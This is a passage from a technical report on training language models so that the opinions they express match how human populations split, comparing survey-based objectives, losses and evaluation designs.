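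Anthropic has tested models against the same goal. Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. These are older models, and Anthropic designed the test itself. Even-handedness also differs from matching the public's distribution of views, because it means treating both sides equally well whether the public splits 50/50 or 80/20.

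These defaults would rule out an assistant that volunteers a randomly drawn political opinion, but they are less restrictive on everyday questions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail. They also concern a small part of what people ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that conversations about politics, public policy or social issues made up about 5.75% of US conversations in the company's consumer app during one week. Only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. People more often asked where candidates stood on an issue, which has a factual answer.

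Developers can also consult a population without making a model match it. OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review model behaviour on value-sensitive subjects and compared their preferences with the Model Spec. It adopted some of the changes their answers suggested and declined others. The participants could influence the rules for every reply without OpenAI having to reproduce how they had divided on any question.

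## Which training objectives remain untried or barely tested?

Suppose a town's residents split 60/40 over closing a street to cars. A developer who wants an assistant's answers to split the same way must decide where the target comes from, whether to match it for the whole population, for groups or for individuals, how to measure the distance between the model's answers and the target, how to estimate the model's shares, and how to protect the quality of the replies. The table sorts the main proposals by these five choices. It includes *distributionally-verifiable rewards* (DVR), a reinforcement-learning method for survey simulation from *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

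| Method | Source of target | Level | Distance | Model's shares from | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues, Cao and colleagues | survey shares | group or country | KL, humans to model | letter probabilities | not included |
| FR-LLM | survey respondents | person | next-token loss | token probabilities | not included |
| GDPO | survey shares | country | KL | belief-token probabilities | DPO loss added |
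| Preference matching | pairwise votes | total | KL, model to target | text probabilities | same score sets target |
| f-DPG | averages chosen by developer | total | several | text probabilities | stays near original model |
| Steering tokens | workforce shares or even split | total | KL | steering-token probabilities | second loss added |
| Team-GRPO | survey shares | country | squared | counts in one group of replies | not included |
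| DVR | survey shares | group | squared or cumulative | running count | accuracy reward added |
| MaD-RL | chosen by researchers | total | four compared | counts in one group of replies | correctness added or used as a gate |
| Stance-distribution matching | chosen by researchers | total, pooled over prompts | KL, model to target | judge's running count | reward added |
| *Sample What You Say* | distribution the model can state | total | maximum mean discrepancy | counts in one group of replies | not included |

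An assistant would need a training method that combines a target measured from people, a count of the views expressed in free text, and a reward for good replies, but no method in the table has all three. GDPO comes closest, but it matches the tokens the model writes before its reply. FR-LLM is the only method that matches whole people, and it has no reward for quality. None of the methods minimises the distance for the worst-matched group, and the losses on survey shares don't account for how many respondents each share is based on.

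Seven objectives would fill some of these gaps. A search of arXiv on 4 December 2026 checked for attempts at four of them: separate human targets in reinforcement learning, Wasserstein losses, uncertain survey shares and training on stated shares. It did not cover worst-group objectives, predicted targets or whole conversations, so the table may omit attempts at those.

### A measured target for each prompt

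MaD-RL used one invented target for every prompt in a run. An assistant would need the human shares $h_x$ for each prompt $x$, and training would look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \mu\, D(h_x, p_{\pi,x})\Big],$$

where $r$ scores the quality of a reply, $p_{\pi,x}$ is the model's mix of views on that prompt, and $\mu$ sets the weight of the match. This objective lets a model learn that people split 60/40 on the street and 20/80 on parking.

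Two attempts cover part of this objective. The survey test by Gao and colleagues had a separate target for each question and country, but no reward for quality. With two samples per question, GRPO without the subtraction of the group average had a squared error of 0.131, much lower than standard GRPO's but higher than Team-GRPO's.

Ma and colleagues combined a reward for accuracy with a reward for matching how groups of people answer. They trained Qwen3-4B on 174 OpinionQA questions, with prompts that described a real respondent by up to 12 traits. The model answered each prompt eight times, reasoning briefly before choosing a numbered answer. For each question and group, they kept a running average of how often the model chose each answer. The reward for an answer was the share of people in one of the respondent's groups who chose it, minus the model's running average for that answer. The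 model received an additional 1 if the answer matched the respondent's own. The table compares this combined reward with the accuracy reward alone and with a KL loss on the answer shares. The last column shows the correlation between the model's group differences and the real ones.

| | Jensen-Shannon divergence, familiar questions | Jensen-Shannon divergence, new questions | Accuracy, new questions | Group differences, new questions |
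|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.169 | 0.120 | 51.5% | 0.231 |
| Accuracy reward only | 0.104 | 0.103 | 53.5% | 0.310 |
| DVR | 0.068 | 0.088 | 53.1% | 0.328 |
| KL loss on shares | 0.008 | 0.031 | 45.9% | 0.062 |

DVR improved the match while barely reducing accuracy, but the KL loss matched the shares far better. Ma and colleagues object that the KL-trained model hardly distinguished between groups. On familiar questions, its divergence was about the same as that of a predictor that gives everyone the national shares (0.007).

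Their version of the KL loss largely explains this. They showed the model a respondent's full profile but trained it toward the answer shares of one of that person's groups, picked at random. Suppose the share of Republicans who give an answer is 30 points above the national share, while the share in each of a Republican respondent's other twelve groups, including the whole population, equals the national share. That respondent's average target is then only about 2 points above the national share. Suh and colleagues avoided this dilution by naming a single group in each prompt, so the result isn't evidence against their method.

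The accuracy reward may also explain part of DVR's remaining error. If 60% of residents want the street closed and the model can't tell which residents do, "close it" earns 0.6 for accuracy on average and "keep it open" earns 0.4. Adding the distribution reward at equal weight gives $0.6 + (0.6 - p)$ for "close it" and $0.4 + (0.4 - (1-p))$ for "keep it open", where $p$ is the model's share of "close it". The two totals are equal at $p = 0.7$, so training would settle at 70/30 instead of 60/40 (ignoring GRPO's rescaling and KL penalty). A quality reward for prose could distort the shares in the same way if a judge prefers one side's arguments.

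As a possible remedy, Kulkarni and colleagues tested a gated reward in MaD-RL. It multiplies correctness by one plus a weighted distribution reward, so wrong answers earn nothing for being rare. Neither gating nor adding the two rewards was consistently better, though adding them gave a closer match on all three peaked targets. Opinions can't be checked for correctness, so a developer would have to gate on a minimum quality instead.

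A small test could rewrite 200 survey questions as ordinary requests for advice or an opinion, using 150 for training and 50 for evaluation. One model would be trained with the objective above, with a judge labelling the view in each reply. A second would get supervised fine-tuning on replies that express each view as often as people do, and a third would get only the quality reward. People would label some of the replies to check the judge. With 200 replies per test question, the standard error of a 60% share is about 3.5 percentage points. If supervised fine-tuning matched the first model's results, the added complexity of reinforcement learning would be hard to justify.

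### Losses that respect the order of answers

Cross-entropy ignores the order of the answers on an opinion scale, whereas a Wasserstein loss takes it into account:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \big|F_p(k) - F_h(k)\big|,$$

where $F_p(k)$ and $F_h(k)$ are the shares of the model's and people's answers at or below option $k$, out of $K$ options. With enough data and a flexible model, this loss and cross-entropy have the same minimum, a perfect match. The order of the answers can help only when the fit is imperfect, for instance because there are few training questions.

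Evidence comparing the Wasserstein and KL losses is mixed. Suh and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with each loss on 90% of OpinionQA and got similar Wasserstein distances on the rest. They kept the KL loss because it also works for unordered answers. In Cao and colleagues' test on African countries, the Wasserstein loss reached a similarity of 0.774 on familiar questions and 0.744 on new ones, against 0.881 and 0.783 for KL, but their similarity score doesn't account for answer order. Their test also produced the puzzling gap between KL and cross-entropy, so the runs may have differed in more than the loss.

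*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) tried two losses that account for the order of ratings when training RoBERTa, an older text classifier, to predict how annotators' ratings were distributed. One equals the Wasserstein distance on ordered rating scales. The paper concluded that neither loss was sufficient alone and added a term to bring the most probable answer closer to people's.

The plain Wasserstein loss might be very slow to restore views that an overconfident assistant has almost lost, because its gradient on an answer's logit is multiplied by the answer's current probability. Suppose people split 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 over expanding car-free streets broadly, expanding them with exemptions and no change, while the model's shares are 0.899, 0.1 and 0.001. Cross-entropy pushes up the logit for "no change" with a gradient of size 0.199, the gap between the human and model shares. Under the Wasserstein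 loss, the gradient is only 0.0019, about a hundred times smaller.

DVR uses a related distance for ordered answers. Its reward for answer $y$ is

$$\sum_{k \ge y} \big(F_h(k) - F_p(k)\big),$$

which is the negative derivative of half the sum of the squared cumulative gaps. For a model at 0.9, 0.1 and 0, an ordinary share-gap reward gives +0.2 to both "with exemptions" and "no change". The cumulative reward gives −0.2 and 0, so it favours "no change", which moves the model further along the scale. Ma and colleagues did not run DVR without this reward, so its own contribution is unknown.

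Adding a cumulative term to cross-entropy should keep the strong push toward rare answers while penalising distant errors more than near ones. The simplest test would train the same model separately with cross-entropy, Wasserstein and the combined loss, on 50, 200 and 800 questions with ordered answers. Researchers should report both total variation and Wasserstein distance, because each loss has an advantage on the measure closest to it. If that order matters, the combined loss should help most with 50 questions.

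### Treating survey shares as uncertain

The usual loss gives a question answered by 12 people the same weight as one answered by 1,200, even though the smaller sample is less reliable. A simple correction is to weight each question's cross-entropy by its number of respondents, which is equivalent to maximizing the likelihood of the answer counts. But the larger poll then gets 100 times the weight of the smaller one, even though each provides evidence about only one question.

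The *Dirichlet-multinomial* likelihood lies between these extremes. It assumes that the true shares for a question scatter around the model's prediction $p$, and that the survey then draws its respondents from the true shares. If $n_i$ of $n$ people choose option $i$, training maximises

$$\log\frac{\Gamma(\kappa)}{\Gamma(n+\kappa)} + \sum_i \log \frac{\Gamma(n_i + \kappa p_i)}{\Gamma(\kappa p_i)},$$

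where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions and a larger $\kappa$ means less scatter. A poll of $n$ people then counts roughly like $n(1+\kappa)/(n+\kappa)$ independent answers. If $\kappa$ is 50, the poll of 12 counts like about 10 answers and the poll of 1,200 like about 49. The larger poll gets five times the weight, and the model has less reason to copy the accidents of a tiny sample.

We found no work that uses this likelihood to train a language model on survey shares. The closest work, *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (2024), applies the Dirichlet-multinomial model to people's labels for images. It starts from a uniform prior and updates it with the observed labels. If 8 of 12 residents want the street closed, this method estimates 9/14, or 64%, instead of 67%. If 800 of 1,200 do, the estimate stays at almost 67%.

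The extra parameter can also hide bad predictions, because training can lower $\kappa$ and treat the errors as scatter, which weakens the training signal that would correct them. The likelihood covers only random sampling error, so if opponents of the closure refuse to take the survey, more respondents will make the wrong share look more certain. Surveys that weight their respondents also need an effective sample size in place of $n$.

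A researcher could compare the usual loss, the count-weighted loss and the Dirichlet-multinomial without collecting new data. They would randomly sample between 10 and 1,000 respondents per group from a large survey, train on those samples with each loss, and treat the full survey as the truth. A fourth run should use the usual loss on shares smoothed toward the national average, because that simple adjustment might provide most of the benefit.

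### Minimising the worst group's distance

A low average distance can hide one group whose views the model gets badly wrong. A developer could instead minimise

$$\max_g \; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} D\big(h_{q,g},\, p_{q,g}\big),$$

the largest distance for any group $g$, averaged over the set of questions $Q$. In practice, training would give every group a weight, multiply the weight by $\exp(\eta D_g)$ after each round, where $D_g$ is the group's current distance and $\eta$ a step size, and rescale. Groups with a poor match would then count for more in the next round. Mohri and colleagues describe a similar algorithm for safety and fairness constraints, in which penalty weights adapt during training, but their language-model experiments tested agreement between answers.

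*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes on the simulated people with the most severe bias. In one example, 37% of middle-aged American men chose 10 on a scale that reflects religious belief, while the model put 90% of its probability on 5. The paper selects groups before training, whereas the objective above moves to another group once the first has improved.

The main risk is sampling error, which makes small groups look badly matched even when the model is right. The group with the largest distance would often be the smallest group, and training would fit noise. Subtracting each group's expected sampling error from its distance before choosing the maximum should reduce this problem. The prompts would also have to identify the group.

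The worst-group objective may bring little gain on American surveys, where Suh and colleagues' ordinary training helped all 22 groups by fairly similar amounts. Countries with very different amounts of survey data would be a better test. For each country, researchers could train on half the respondents and measure the distance between the model's predictions and the other half's answers. They could compare the ordinary average objective with the worst-group objective, with and without the noise correction. They should also report the average distance across countries, because improving the fit for the worst country may worsen it for all the others.

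### Training on the shares a model can state

Suppose a prompt describes a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model might write "60% heads, 40% tails" when asked for the probabilities, yet answer "heads" in 95% of separate simulated flips. The stated shares $s_0(x)$ could then serve as the target for its samples:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[D(s_0(x),\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

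If the stated shares are 60% heads and 40% tails but the model samples heads 95% of the time, a reward equal to the stated share minus the sampled share gives −0.35 to heads and +0.35 to tails. Training then lowers the share of heads until it reaches 60%, which is correct for the coin because the prompt contained the answer. This closes the knowledge-to-simulation gap without any survey data.

For opinions, the shares a model states can be wrong. The table shows what perfect training would do to a model that stated a 60/40 split on the street closure but whose sampled answers split 95/5.

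| Residents who want it closed | Error before training | Error after training |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35 points | 0 points |
| 70% | 25 points | 10 points |
| 90% | 5 points | 30 points |

In the last row, the overconfident samples happened to be close to the truth, and training replaced them with a worse estimate. The method helps only where the stated shares are more accurate than the samples, as they were on average for GPT-4o in Jang and colleagues' survey test.

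*Sample What You Say* is the closest attempt. It explains that scoring a whole group of answers by its distance from the target would fail in GRPO, because every answer would get the same score and subtracting the group average would leave nothing to learn from. The witness reward, which is derived from a distance between distributions called the *maximum mean discrepancy*, avoids this by scoring each answer separately. The improvement in sampling held on targets that were not in training. For opinions, such a result shows that the model samples as instructed, but the distance between its distribution and real people's opinions has to be measured separately.

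The stated shares should also come from a frozen copy of the model. If they came from the model being trained, it could close the gap by changing its stated shares to 95/5 instead of changing its sampling to 60/40.

Researchers could usefully train three copies of a model on several hundred survey questions with known results, giving each copy a different target. One would learn to match the share of people the model says would choose each answer, another would learn to match those stated shares after a correction fitted to a few surveys, and the third would learn to match the real shares. On new questions, researchers would compare each copy's sampled answers with both the original model's stated shares and the human answers. Comparing the first two copies with the third would show how much of their remaining error comes from their targets.

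### Predicting targets for questions no survey has asked

Pollsters will never ask most of the questions that people put to an assistant. A developer could train a survey predictor on the questions they have asked, use it to estimate the shares $\hat h_x$ for new questions, and then train the assistant toward those estimates:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{new}}\big[D(\hat h_x,\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

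This would connect survey prediction, the area with the best evidence, to the replies that users read. Errors measured in total variation distance at worst add up, so if the predictor is 0.10 from the population and the assistant is 0.05 from the predictor, the assistant is at most 0.15 from the population.

The predictor's errors will probably be largest where the assistant most needs it. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the KL-trained model's divergence was about four times as high on new questions as on familiar ones, even though both sets came from the same survey panel. A predictor trained on old surveys may also predict a moderate split on any unfamiliar question, which would teach the assistant to overstate disagreement where people mostly agree.

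Someone also has to list the possible answers. When Kulkarni and colleagues removed the options from prompts such as one about the five oceans, the divergence on new topics rose from 0.047–0.200 to 0.141–0.429, and the share of invalid answers rose from at most 4% to at least 9.8%. Those questions have a short, agreed list of answers, which political and personal questions usually lack.

Polls taken after the model's pretraining would make a good test. Researchers could train the predictor only on earlier polls, then have it estimate the results of the later ones from the questions alone. They could then train one copy of an assistant on those estimates, a second on the real shares for the same questions, and a third on an even split over the options. If the first copy did no better than the third, the predictor would be adding nothing. The test should also include questions with lopsided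 results, to check whether the assistant invents disagreement.

### Matching over a whole conversation

Suppose 60% of a town's residents want a street closed. Of those, 80% also want more bus lanes, compared with 30% of the other residents, so 60% of all residents want more bus lanes. An assistant that supports each proposal 60% of the time, independently of its other answer, matches both totals. But after arguing for closure, it still supports bus lanes only 60% of the time, when it should do so 80% of the time to match the residents who want closure.

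The target here is the joint distribution of the positions $s_1, \dots, s_T$ taken in the $T$ turns of a conversation. The KL divergence splits neatly by turn:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_H \,\|\, P_\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_{<t} \sim P_H}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_H(s_t \mid s_{<t}) \,\|\, P_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $s_{<t}$ stands for the positions in earlier turns. For the assistant above, the first turn contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.13. The formula means that ordinary next-token training on one person's answers in sequence already has the right minimum, as long as the model can see the earlier turns. FR-LLM relies on this for questionnaires.

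Training a model to simulate realistic conversation doesn't necessarily teach it to match the distribution of human views. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) trains models with a judge that gives each simulated interaction a score and written criticism, covering qualities such as believability and consistent knowledge. Because the judge evaluates each interaction separately, a model could get the highest score every time by simulating one very believable type of person. A training objective could use this score to measure the quality of each interaction and add a separate term for the mix of people.

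The target distribution is hard to define for real conversations. Survey respondents all answer the same questions, but a user's next question depends on what the assistant has said, and no survey records how people would have continued that exchange. Combinations of answers also multiply quickly as topics are added. Ten yes-or-no topics produce 1,024 combinations, and a few thousand respondents are too few to estimate how common each one is without assuming some structure.

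A fixed script would avoid the first problem. Researchers could choose three related questions that the same respondents answered, rewrite them as requests in ordinary language, and ask them in the same order in 500 conversations. They would train one model on each question separately and another on each respondent's three answers in sequence, with every answer written as prose. If the two models matched the single questions equally well, any difference in how often each of the eight combinations of answers appeared would show the benefit of training on the sequence. They could also put an unrelated request between the questions, since a model that keeps a consistent set of views only in consecutive turns would have limited use in a long conversation.
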